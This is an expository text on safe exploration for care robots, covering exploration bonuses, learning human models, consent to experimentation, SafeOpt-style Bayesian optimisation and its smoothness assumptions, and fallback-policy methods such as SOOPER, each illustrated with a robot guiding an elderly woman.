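An exploration bonus gives the agent a reason to gather information by adding λ points to the reward for each unit of uncertainty it expects to encounter. Another method is to require a minimum amount of that uncertainty and let the agent maximise its ordinary reward while meeting that requirement. Suppose a robot can walk a woman to the kitchen by three routes, all within the limit on harm. The usual route earns 10 points and yields 1 unit of information, the hall earns 8 and yields 4, and the garden earns 3 and yields 12.

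With a bonus, the robot takes the usual route if λ is below about 0.64 and the garden if it is above. No value of λ makes it choose the hall, which is the sensible compromise. With a minimum of 3 units, it chooses the hall, and with a minimum of 1 it stays on the usual route because that route is already informative enough. Vignola and colleagues prefer a minimum partly for this reason, and because a bonus needs careful tuning. The minimum also determines when the agent stops exploring, because it stops once no safe policy can meet the minimum.

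But a minimum doesn't account for the reward the robot gives up to get the information. If the only informative route earned −20 points, the robot would still have to take it. Both methods also measure how uncertain the robot's models are, not whether reducing that uncertainty would affect any decision. A robot could satisfy either method by studying how the woman's cat moves, although that information has almost no value to her.

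### Moving so as to learn about a person

A care robot has to learn how a person responds to it by acting near her. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot and a person crossing the same space towards separate goals. The person heads for her goal and veers away from the robot, more strongly when it is close. The robot starts with a wrong model of this behaviour and corrects it at every step, while a safety controller changes any movement that would bring the two too close.

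Pandya and Liu compared three strategies, using "risk" to mean the risk of a wrong prediction, not of an injury. A risk-neutral robot heads for its own goal and learns from whatever happens. A risk-seeking robot chooses the movement that makes its model of the person most uncertain, because this may reduce the uncertainty later, and it tends to stay near the person as a result. A risk-averse robot chooses the movement that keeps the uncertainty lowest.

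They measured how well the robot predicted the person's next position during the encounter, and how well its final model predicted new encounters in which the robot simply pursued its goal. They also counted how often the safety controller intervened. The averages per encounter of 100 steps were:

| What the robot had to learn | Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person moves regardless of the robot | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
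| How the person reacts to the robot | 19.7 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | 13.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Both, with a neural network as the model | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The robot's strategy made almost no difference when it only had to learn those of the person's movements that didn't depend on it. When it had to learn the person's reactions, the risk-seeking robot ended up with the best model for new encounters. The risk-averse robot ran away, which made the person easy to predict because the robot no longer affected them. Its predictions during the encounter soon became accurate, but its model did worse on new encounters than the risk-neutral robot's. Selecting the robot with the lowest errors during the encounter would therefore have meant selecting the one that learned least.

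While learning the better model, the risk-seeking robot triggered about 20 interventions in 100 steps, three times as many as the risk-neutral robot. The interventions also made its model less accurate, because they kept the robot out of the close range where the person reacted most. When Pandya and Liu made the person react more strongly from further away, this loss of accuracy was no longer significant, and the risk-seeking robot also had more freedom to move safely than the risk-neutral one. So a robot may be able to learn from two metres away how a woman steps aside for it, but it cannot learn from that distance how she responds when it pulls her arm.

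These were simulations, so the person could not trip or get annoyed. The safety controller also allows for prediction errors of up to three standard deviations, which gives 99.7 per cent protection only if the robot's estimate of its uncertainty about the person is correct.

A robot may gain most from intruding on people where there are few of them, as in a home. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, simulated a robot that approaches people to infer their personalities from how they move. With one person in a ring-shaped arrangement, the robot had 2,029 close encounters, compared with 82 for a robot that did not seek encounters, and its error was about half as large. With 100 people, who kept meeting one another, its error was only 13 per cent lower.

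Ji and colleagues then had 20 volunteers steer a figure through a crowd on a screen. The volunteers had signed consent forms, but nobody told them that one of the other figures might be a robot studying them. The robot sorted them into two personality types with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the more common type. Afterwards, 80 per cent said that no figure had behaved unacceptably. Ji and colleagues take this as proof that the robot kept people comfortable, but four of the 20 apparently did object to something, even though the game could not hurt them.

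### How people change when a robot studies them

To simplify the problem, Ji and colleagues assume that people do not try to influence the robot. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues that robots cannot treat people as moving obstacles, because people react to what a robot does. Someone who knows the robot is trying to learn will start to teach it. People adapt even without knowing this. In one experiment Dragan describes, a robot chose how to hold an object so that people would take it in a more comfortable way. A robot that hands a woman a cup to learn how far her wrist can turn is therefore partly observing the effect of its own grip.

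This matters for the test of the resident's legs. If she knows that the robot is testing her, she may brace herself and pass, then relax during the real lift and fall. Suppose this happens in one out of ten tests done when she cannot bear weight. Even if the test itself never makes her fall, it has the same value as one with q at 0.1, and its risk is ten times the cap. The robot might get a more accurate reading by testing her without warning, but an unexpected loss of support is dangerous, and she would not have agreed to it.

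### Consent to being a source of data

People who put a little weight on a sore ankle to see whether it holds are also taking a risk to get information. Mahajan and Seymour describe such probing as a rational way to prevent larger losses later. In this case, the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. But when a robot tests a woman's legs to collect data, she risks falling, and the benefit may go mostly to later customers.

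The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires freely given, informed consent before people take part in real-world tests under Article 60. *Article 60*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list mainly covers uses such as recruitment and policing, so it may not include a robot that counts as high-risk because it is a machine or a medical device. The consent rule also covers only tests, and a robot that keeps learning after a family buys it may no longer count as being tested.

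Medicine has had rules for experiments on people since the Nuremberg Code of 1947. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI companies experiment constantly without comparable checks. In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen describes the same concern about tests such as trials of self-driving cars on public roads. A learning agent adds a further difficulty because it chooses the experiments itself. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues consider the ethical questions about such autonomous experimentation urgent and unanswered.

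On the day the robot arrives, nobody can list for the woman everything it will try. She can agree to kinds of test, such as letting her carry part of her weight while a carer is in the room, and to a cap on the risk, such as fewer than one fall in 1,000 tests. Agreeing to a trade between risk and information is much harder, because her risk would depend on how much the robot later estimates the information to be worth. This is another argument for the cap, but it does not apply to a resident with dementia who cannot understand the cap, or to a visitor whom nobody has asked.

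Consent from each person also doesn't make the distribution of risk fair. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that the burden of exploration can fall unfairly on one group. It also reports that adding a majority population can increase that group's burden, even though the extra data speed up learning overall. The frailest residents could be such a group if robots learn mostly from stronger people and still have the most to learn about the frail.

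### Fear as a separate memory

Animals also have to learn without getting killed, and the brain appears to handle danger partly in a separate system. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether this separation helps. Their simulated agent has an ordinary learner, which combines rewards and punishments into one score for each action. It also has a fear system, which learns only how much punishment to expect in each state and pushes the agent to withdraw. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets the fear system's influence.

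In one version, the weight ω is fixed. In another, it is 6.5 times a running average of the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, capped at 1. An average error of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.65, and one of 0.02 gives 0.13. The agent is therefore more cautious when its predictions are poor and less cautious as they improve.

Mahajan and colleagues ran these agents for 1,000 episodes on a grid where they had to reach a reward and some squares were painful. Raising a fixed ω to 0.5 reduced the total pain but made the agent take more steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it stopped pursuing the goal and kept wandering. The agent with a flexible ω incurred almost as little pain as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

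In a maze with two arms, the left arm held a reward of 0.1, and the right held a reward of 1 behind painful squares that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. An agent without fear went to each arm about equally often, while an agent with fear settled for the small reward. The fearful agent remembered pain separately from reward, so later gains could not erase its memory of the pain, as they would if both were combined in a single score. This resembles the separate cost in a constrained Markov decision process, but fear only biases the agent's choice and does not guarantee that pain stays within a limit. Mahajan and Seymour report that other researchers have used a similar division in a wheeled robot in mazes, where learning to avoid pain early helped it reach its goals later.

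A robot that used surprise to set its caution would have two weaknesses. First, surprise does not distinguish randomness from ignorance. In the grid, ω levelled off at 0.42 because one move in ten went astray at random, no matter how well the agent knew the grid. Second, surprise comes only after the event, too late to prevent a slip on a waxed floor.

Mahajan and colleagues looked for flexible fear in 28 healthy volunteers using virtual reality. In each trial, a jellyfish appeared and the volunteer had 2.5 seconds to touch it or pull back, and could then receive a painful shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, half of the trials in the first half of the experiment ended in a shock, whatever the volunteer chose. In the second half, the right choice avoided a shock 80 per cent of the time. Over 240 trials, the volunteers received an average of 89 shocks, compared with the 120 expected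 by chance.

The direct measures of behaviour showed no statistically significant effect of fear, partly because a fearful withdrawal looks the same as a random one. The support comes from modelling, where a flexible ω fitted the choices and reaction times better than a fixed one. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a single learner more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly. They also note that uncertainty always fell from the first half of the experiment to the second, so a fear that simply wore off with time could have produced much the same pattern.

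## Exploring only inside a set of actions known to be safe

A robot that has to keep falls below a cap can limit itself to actions it can already certify as safe from its data, and use the results to certify more. The best-known algorithm for this is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a few settings in as few trials as possible by fitting a Gaussian process to the results so far. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robot controllers and automate deep brain stimulation (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024).

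Suppose a robot guiding a woman who uses a walking frame has to find a good speed for her. On every walk it measures a safety margin, which is well above zero while she is steady and falls below zero when she starts to tip. The goal is to try faster speeds without ever letting the margin fall below zero.

### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

SafeOpt needs a seed, at least one setting already known to be safe. The robot's seed is 0.30 m/s, a speed at which a physiotherapist has often walked with the woman, and the measurements there show a margin of at least 0.6. The designer also assumes that the margin changes by at most 4 per m/s, a limit on the slope called a Lipschitz bound and written L. Since 0.6/4 = 0.15, the margin cannot drop below zero within 0.15 m/s of the seed, so SafeOpt certifies every speed from 0.15 to 0.45 m/s as safe.

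The algorithm then repeats five steps, with h for the safety threshold, which is zero here:

1. From all results so far, compute a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the margin at every setting x. These are the Gaussian process's mean minus and plus β standard deviations, and later rounds can only tighten them.
2. Add to the safe set every setting x′ for which some x in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.
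3. Mark as "expanders" the settings in the set that could enlarge it, meaning that u(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some x′ outside.
4. Mark the settings that could still turn out to be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
5. Try the marked setting with the widest gap between its two bounds.

If the upper bound on the margin at 0.30 m/s is 0.7, even the best result from another walk at that speed would certify speeds only up to 0.475 m/s. The robot has never tried 0.45 m/s, where the margin could be anything from 0 to 0.9, so a good result there could certify speeds up to 0.675 m/s. The gap between the bounds is also wider at 0.45 m/s, so the robot tries that speed. If the walk raises the lower bound there to 0.4, speeds up to 0.55 m/s join the safe set. If the lower bound at 0.55 m/s then turns out to be 0.1, the next step is only 0.025 m/s.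 The steps shrink with the margin, so the robot can approach the edge of the safe region without crossing it.

In the original algorithm, one function measures both safety and success. A patient's comfort, for example, should be as high as possible and must never fall below some level. Later versions measure the two separately, so the robot could look for the pace the woman likes best while keeping her margin above zero. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of search from constrained Bayesian optimisation, where only the final setting has to meet the limit.

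If the bounds hold and L is right, SafeOpt provably never tries an unsafe setting and ends up close to the best one it can safely reach, with a probability the designer chooses. But it has to check every point on a grid. With 100 values per parameter, three parameters give a million grid points and six give a trillion, so the algorithm becomes impractical above about three parameters.

### Being able to return

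SafeOpt lets an agent jump from any certified setting to any other, but a robot in a house has to pass through the states in between. A state can also be harmless in itself but impossible to leave. Suppose the robot could guide the woman down a high step to a garden bench. She would be steady there, but neither of them could get back up the step.

Two later algorithms, SafeMDP (2016) and GoOSE (2019), adapted SafeOpt to movement between states. GoOSE also directs the search towards a goal, so the agent uses its trials on states that might help it get there. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) builds on both algorithms and spells out three conditions: the state must be safe, the agent must be able to reach it through safe states, and the agent must be able to return through safe states to the set it started from.

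An algorithm can work backwards from the known safe set to find the states from which the robot can return to it. Suppose the living room is the known safe set, and the hall, the porch and the bench have all passed the test on the margin. The hall stays because one move leads from it to the living room, and the porch stays because one move leads from it to the hall. No move leads from the bench to any of these, so the algorithm drops it, and the robot will never take the woman there, even if she would be steady there.

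### The smoothness bound

The algorithm certifies 0.45 m/s as safe because the designer assumed that the margin falls by at most 4 per m/s. If it can fall by 8, the margin at 0.45 m/s could be 0.6 − 8 × 0.15 = −0.6, and the woman could fall at a certified speed. With the correct figure, the robot would have gone no faster than 0.375 m/s. Walks at 0.30 m/s cannot reveal the error, because they don't show how quickly the margin falls at higher speeds. She may walk evenly until the pace forces her into short, hurried steps.

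The slope can also be steepest just past the edge of the safe region. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its error by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999, an error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. A designer who had measured the effect of small changes in the constant at values well below 1 would have had no warning of this growth.

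SafeOpt makes a second smoothness assumption through β, the factor that sets the width of its bounds. To choose a valid β, the designer must know B, the upper limit on the true function's norm that Gaussian process guarantees depend on. The norm measures the function's size and roughness. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of this norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number for B. Measurements don't supply that number either. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the smoothest curve through a set of measurements has the smallest norm of all the curves that fit them. The true function's norm is therefore at least that large, but a finite number of measurements puts no upper limit on it.

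Some versions of SafeOpt don't use the slope bound. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which tunes small flying robots, certifies a setting as safe if the Gaussian process's lower bound for that setting is high enough. The designer has one fewer number to guess, but safety depends entirely on β and the kernel.

### A shortcut that broke the limit

Designers who do not know B cannot compute a valid β. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

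To test the shortcut, they generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. They set each safety threshold a fifth of a standard deviation below the function's average, so that part of the range was safe and part was not. They gave SafeOpt the right kernel and a slope bound 10 per cent above the steepest true slope, with β fixed at 2, and ran it 10,000 times on each function with noisy measurements. On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs broke the safety limit. The average failure rate across all the functions was 3.95 per cent.

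A valid β would have been above 10 in this test, because the formula starts with the norm and adds to it. The shortcut therefore made the bounds less than a fifth as wide as the proof requires. The slope bound was correct, so it cannot explain the violations. The functions were artificial, and a real person's balance may vary more gently with speed. But the robot's designer cannot know in advance whether the woman resembles the average function or the worst one, and cannot tune β by counting how often she falls.

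### Using valid bounds

Fiedler and colleagues next computed β from a valid formula and varied the value of B they supplied. They also tested their own algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety does not depend on B. In the results below, a final performance of 0 per cent means the chosen setting only just met the safety threshold, and 100 per cent means it was the best possible.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Same, on the worst function | Final performance |
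|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With the correct norm, the valid formula prevented every violation, but in almost a third of the runs the bounds were so wide that the algorithm could not begin to explore. Doubling B for safety raised that share to two thirds. Understating B brought the violations back, with 1,338 in 10,000 runs on the worst function, although the designer had asked for at most 1 per cent. Violations also returned when Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm the right norm but a kernel that treated distant settings as too similar. The valid formula therefore still requires a value for B, which the shortcut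 was meant to avoid.

### Estimating the smoothness from data

Another reply is to estimate B during the search. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, proposed an algorithm that does this, and Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues improved it a year later. After each trial, the newer algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with all the measurements so far, apart from noise. It computes the norm of each function and chooses a B larger than roughly nine tenths of the norms. As data accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens.

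The estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions with known norms. Tokmak and colleagues then changed the simulated robots' environment, for example by adding wind, and used the algorithm to adjust the robots' policies. It improved every policy without breaking the limit. SafeOpt crashed a simulated lunar lander when B was too small and made little progress when B was too large. The new algorithm also tuned the balancing of a real pendulum over 30 trials, all of them safe.

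With the settings in these tests, the proof gives 99 per cent confidence that a run stays safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. A care home would want a far higher probability, which the designer can require by choosing stricter settings. The harder problem is that the proof assumes the norm of the true function behaves like another random draw from the same source as the 1,000 generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function. If the woman's balance collapses at a certain pace and the random functions seldom drop so sharply, the estimate of B will probably be too low.

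The method of Wenzel and colleagues has a firmer theoretical basis. They measure the function at more and more closely spaced points and compute the norm of the smoothest curve through them. As points are added, the norm rises and then levels off. For several common kernels, the theory describes how it levels off, so they can extrapolate to the value it would reach with infinitely many points. But the method requires noise-free measurements and a range that is safe to measure throughout. An engineer who wants to approximate a slow computer calculation with a faster one can meet these requirements, but the walking robot would have to try dangerous speeds.

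Wenzel and colleagues write that the problem still has no general solution. Other new algorithms leave it to the user. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, handles more kinds of measurement noise but still assumes a known norm.

### Assuming something people can check

LoSBO keeps the slope bound and replaces B with a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring y at a setting x, it certifies every x′ for which

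y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

If the robot measures a margin of 0.7 at 0.30 m/s and its sensors are never off by more than 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.6, which again certifies speeds up to 0.45 m/s. The Gaussian process now only helps choose which certified speed to try next, so a mistake in it can waste a walk but cannot make an unsafe speed look safe. If L and E are right, the guarantee is certain rather than probable.

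LoSBO had no violations and the best final performance in the comparison, but Fiedler and colleagues had computed L from the true functions, as they had for SafeOpt. The test therefore does not show what happens when L is wrong. For the woman, a true slope of 8 is as dangerous under LoSBO as under SafeOpt. PACSBO's designers object that people usually do not know L or E either. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that it will find the best reachable setting, although it explored well in the tests.

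The advantage of a slope is that people can judge its size, which nobody can do for a norm in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the slope from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. A physiotherapist could estimate how much steadiness the woman loses with each extra 0.1 m/s, and at what pace her gait might suddenly change.

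A machine can sometimes explore safely if it knows the limit of a quantity that sensors can measure. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, tuned the thermal system of an electric vehicle, whose components have such limits in their operating guidelines. Their agent takes smaller steps as the measured value approaches the limit. With the simplest choice of constants in their formula, a step taken 10 units away is about seven times as large as one taken 1 unit away. On a vehicle test bench, the method came within 2 per cent of the best efficiency while dealing with the safety limits. The method relies on small steps having small effects and on sensors detecting danger early enough to respond. These conditions are more likely to hold for a thermal system, which usually changes gradually, than for a person, who can trip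 and start to fall between one step and the next.

### Safe regions cut off from the seed

Even with the right bounds, SafeOpt can miss the best setting. Suppose the woman is steady up to 0.50 m/s, and again from 0.70 to 0.90 m/s, where she can take long steps. In between she wobbles, because the pace is too fast for her usual short steps and too slow for long ones. The robot will never try her best speed, 0.80 m/s.

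To certify 0.70 m/s from 0.45 m/s, the robot would need a margin of at least 4 × 0.25 = 1 at 0.45. That margin would also certify every speed in between, including 0.60, which is unsafe, so no valid bound can give a margin that large.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the goal as finding the best setting within the largest region that an algorithm can safely reach from its seed. An algorithm can meet that goal and still leave the woman shuffling for years. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) presents an alternative that avoids this problem but requires a seed set that meets stronger conditions. If the safety limits are linear, the number of seed points only needs to grow in proportion to the number of settings.

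The designer could also add a second seed at 0.80 m/s, if the physiotherapist has walked with the woman at that speed. But the robot would still have to pass through 0.60 m/s to bring her up to 0.80 from a standstill. SafeOpt would not detect this problem because it does not model how one speed leads to another. An algorithm that checks states would block the transition.

### Chance and unknown objects

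SafeMDP and GoOSE do not properly account for randomness in an action's outcome. For example, a robot's wheels can slip, or an object it pushes may slide or tip over. Shinde and colleagues designed Safe Stochastic Explorer for such cases. It must be given the probabilities of the possible movements in advance, but it learns which states are unsafe as it explores.

The grid version of the algorithm keeps a state only if some action there has a chance of leading back towards the safe set and no chance of leaving the certified states. Suppose each attempt to return succeeds with probability 0.35, and a failed attempt leaves the robot in a state with the same chance of success. The robot is then certain to get back eventually, after about 2.9 attempts on average (1/0.35). The algorithm applies a similar test to the way out, so every state the robot might land in by accident must be certified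 too.

Shinde and colleagues compared it with a version of GoOSE that they had modified to check whether its next intended state was safe. In the first two simulated tasks, a ground robot had to cross terrain with hazards such as craters. In the third, a robot arm had to cross a table by pushing past objects that looked alike but differed in weight and balance, without tipping any by more than about 18 degrees.

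| Simulated task | Trials | Violations, GoOSE-based | Violations, Explorer | Reached the goal, GoOSE-based | Reached the goal, Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| Continuous terrain | 425 | 49.8% | 6.8% | 41.8% | 70.4% |
| Unknown objects | 55 | 50.9% | 3.6% or 0% | 36.4% | 81.8% or 76.4% |

The two figures in the last row come from two versions of the algorithm. The version that assumed more randomness never tipped anything too far, but it reached the goal less often.

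The grid was an extreme test. The robot moved as intended only 35 per cent of the time, so a method that ignores chance was bound to do badly. Zero violations in 80 trials is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3.7 per cent, far above a cap of one fall in 1,000. Outside the grid, the algorithm no longer guarantees that the robot can return, so the robot may get stuck.

Each time one version of the method finds nothing more to explore, it lowers its standard of safety by reducing β by 1 per cent, down to a minimum of 1.45. On the continuous terrain, this raised the share of goals reached from 70.4 to 88.5 per cent and the share of violations from 6.8 to 9.9 per cent. All the tests with unknown objects used this version. Shinde and colleagues consider a fixed β sufficient in practice, citing the papers on SafeMDP and GoOSE, but a fixed β of 2 failed in the tests by Fiedler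 and colleagues.

The arm handles unknown objects by recording its own position relative to each one, so that what it learns about an object still applies after the object moves. It keeps a separate Gaussian process for each object and uses the worst of their bounds. Shinde and colleagues demonstrated this on a real arm with Pringles cans filled to different heights with rocks and packing foam. They showed two arrangements, one with the cans close together and one with them further apart. In both, the arm found cans it could push aside and reached the far side of the table without tipping any too far. An arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over.

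The algorithm ignores collisions between objects and needs some prior knowledge of how smoothly the danger varies. It also assumes that each object's response to a push stays the same over time. This is reasonable for a can of rocks, but a woman who was steady at 0.45 m/s after breakfast may not be steady at that speed when she walks back from dinner.

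## Exploring with a safe policy to fall back on

SafeOpt and its successors certify settings or states one at a time. That works for a walking speed, but a modern robot's policy is usually a neural network with many thousands of weights, too many to search one by one. The robot can instead keep a fallback policy that its designers trust to be safe, and switch to it whenever the learned policy might break the limit. Suppose the robot already has a slow way of walking the woman to the kitchen, with a pause every few steps. It can try a quicker walk as long as it could still switch to the slow one and finish the morning within its budget for harm. The slow walk therefore has to be safe from any point where the robot might switch, such as the middle of a quick turn, as well as from her chair.

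### A fallback from recorded walks

A robot can learn a fallback policy without moving if somebody has recorded earlier walks, for instance with a carer steering it. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning, and it is prone to overestimating actions that never occur in the records. The robot estimates an action's value partly from the best action it could take next, and if that next action isn't in the records, its estimated value can be far too high, as Upadhyay explains in *UNIQ* (2026). The robot can't try the action to correct the estimate, so it carries the error into every estimate that builds on it.

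The usual remedy is to penalize uncertainty, for example by subtracting two standard deviations from each predicted value. The robot may then choose the carer's usual slow turn over a quick turn that rarely appears in the records, even if the quick turn has a higher predicted value. A fallback policy must also keep harm within the set limit, so the designer adds the uncertainty to the predicted harm. Wendl and colleagues applied both penalties using 25,000 recorded steps from a small race car, or roughly ten minutes of driving.

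It is hard to know in advance how heavy the penalty should be. Upadhyay tested several weights on simulated robots, using scores on which 100 is about expert level. With a weight of 1 instead of no penalty, a walking robot's score dropped from 82.5 to 77.4 and a hopping robot's from 58.1 to 13.7. Choosing the weight separately for each of four tasks raised the average score only slightly, from 57.7 with no penalty to 59.4, and that gain rests on one run per task. The scores measure only reward, not how often the robots fell.

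UNIQ's second source of caution varies from state to state. UNIQ divides the ensemble's disagreement by a threshold computed from held-out data, as in conformal prediction, and makes the value estimates more pessimistic where the result is high. Without that scaling, the hopping robot's score dropped from 59.3 to 16.1. Upadhyay points out that the calibration holds only when it is computed, because the networks keep changing as they train.

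### A fallback from a simulator

A designer who has a simulator can use it to find the fallback, as long as the simulator's largest possible error is known. Suppose the simulator predicts that the woman sways 4 cm when the robot turns, and the designer is sure that the error is at most 3 cm. The fallback then has to stay within the budget for any sway from 1 to 7 cm. More generally, it has to be safe in every world f for which |f − μ₀| ≤ u, where μ₀ is the simulator's prediction and u is the largest possible error for each state and action.

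Nobody can go through all those worlds, so for their simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained fallbacks in simulators with randomly altered properties, such as friction, the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. They penalized the actions whose results differed most between simulators. This makes the fallback cautious only about properties the designers thought to alter.

### When to hand over

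SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues propose, decides on the handover by keeping a running account. Before each action it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast, Q, of the cost still to come. The forecast assumes that the robot takes the proposed action once and follows the fallback from then on. With d for the budget, the learned policy keeps control if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d

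and otherwise the fallback acts.

Suppose the budget is 10 units, the discount is negligible, and each second in which the woman is unsteady uses 1 unit. She has been unsteady for 4 seconds, and the learned policy would take the corner quickly. The models predict that taking the corner quickly and then walking slowly will use 3 more units, and their disagreement adds 2. The total is 9, so the robot goes ahead. At the next step, 5 units have been used and the forecast is 5.5. The total of 10.5 exceeds the budget, so the robot switches to the slow walk. It switches before the budget runs out because an action that passes the check always leaves enough for the fallback to finish the task. The robot repeats the check at every step, so the learned policy can resume if the slow walk uses less of the budget than forecast.

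To be sure of the forecast, the robot would have to find the worst of all the worlds that fit its data, which is impractical. SOOPER follows the average model instead and adds λ times the models' uncertainty to the cost of every step. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is at least as high as the worst case if

λ = C (γ/(1 − γ)) (1 + √n) β/σ

where C is the larger of the highest cost of a step and a bound on the kernel, n is the number of state coordinates, β sets the width of the error bands and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, six coordinates and a β of 7.6, λ comes to about 2,600/σ. An uncertainty of only a thousandth of the noise would then add 2.6 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1, and the fallback would hardly ever let go. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues tried several weights. Heavier ones kept the cost more reliably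 within the budget, and lighter ones earned more reward.

The safety theorem guarantees that, with a probability the designer chooses, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. It assumes Gaussian noise, known smoothness bounds, error bands that contain the true values, and a fallback policy that is safe in every environment consistent with what the robot knows at the start. Rare bad falls are still possible because the guarantee limits only the average cost.

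### Practising in a world that ends at the handover

The learned policy trains in a world model, where a fall hurts nobody. A simulated episode ends when the real robot would hand control to the fallback, and the policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. If the fallback's slow walk would earn 3 from the corner onwards and a quick walk within the budget would earn 8, training favours the quick walk. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early ending, the agent kept incurring high costs in two tasks, because it got no training signal that it was triggering the fallback.

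In simulation, the policy also earns an exploration bonus where the models disagree, which draws it to unfamiliar corners. On the real walk, the same disagreement raises the predicted cost, so the robot switches to the slow walk sooner. Each visit supplies data that reduces the disagreement, so the learned policy keeps control a little longer the next time.

A second theorem limits the reward lost during learning. Over N episodes, the total shortfall against the best permitted policy grows at most in proportion to √N times a power of the information the data could contain. If the information factor stayed constant, the bound on the average shortfall would be a tenth as large after 100 episodes as after one. ActSafe (2025), an earlier algorithm from the same group at ETH Zurich, lacks such a bound. It stays within a pessimistic limit on cost, but it spends its first episodes only gathering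 information and pursues reward afterwards, so its reward guarantee covers only the final policy. With ActSafe, the robot would take the woman on odd detours for a week before it began using efficient routes.

### How SOOPER did in tests

Wendl and colleagues trained fallbacks under altered physics in five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, and then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. It stayed within the budget throughout training in all five. None of the other methods that did so earned clearly more reward. SOOPER also stayed within budget when the researchers disturbed every action by a random amount of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the fallbacks had not been trained with such disturbances. Each cost in these tests is an average over a batch of 128 runs, so the results support the claim about expected cost but reveal little about the worst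 single run.

The algorithm was then tested on a real remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. With a fallback from a simple simulator, the car eventually earned about twice the fallback's reward and stayed within its budget in all five repetitions. A fallback from the ten minutes of recorded driving also worked. Touching a tyre used up budget equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a gentle bump used little, though a gentle bump might still hurt a frail person.

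The choice of fallback can affect how quickly a robot learns. In a simulated navigation task, a hand-written fallback that only braked kept the robot within its limits, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback that had learned an easier version of the task. Agents that started from scratch had not learned the task after 200 episodes with either fallback. A fallback trained on an easier version of the task therefore also gives the learner a starting point, unlike one that only brakes.

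### Safe in every sampled model

SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, has no handover. It settles the question before the episode begins, by looking for a policy that is safe in each of M models of the world:

J_c(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for every m from 1 to M

The small margin Δ allows for the gap between the truth and the closest model. Suppose five models predict that a new way of walking the woman to the kitchen will have a cost of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12, with a budget of 10 and a margin of 0.5. The average is 6.8, so a robot that relied on the average would try it. SBSRL rejects it because one model predicts 12. Among the policies that pass and provide at least a minimum amount of information, the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The robot in the earlier example went through the hall because of this rule.

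The proof requires enough models for one of them to lie close to the truth. The formula is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

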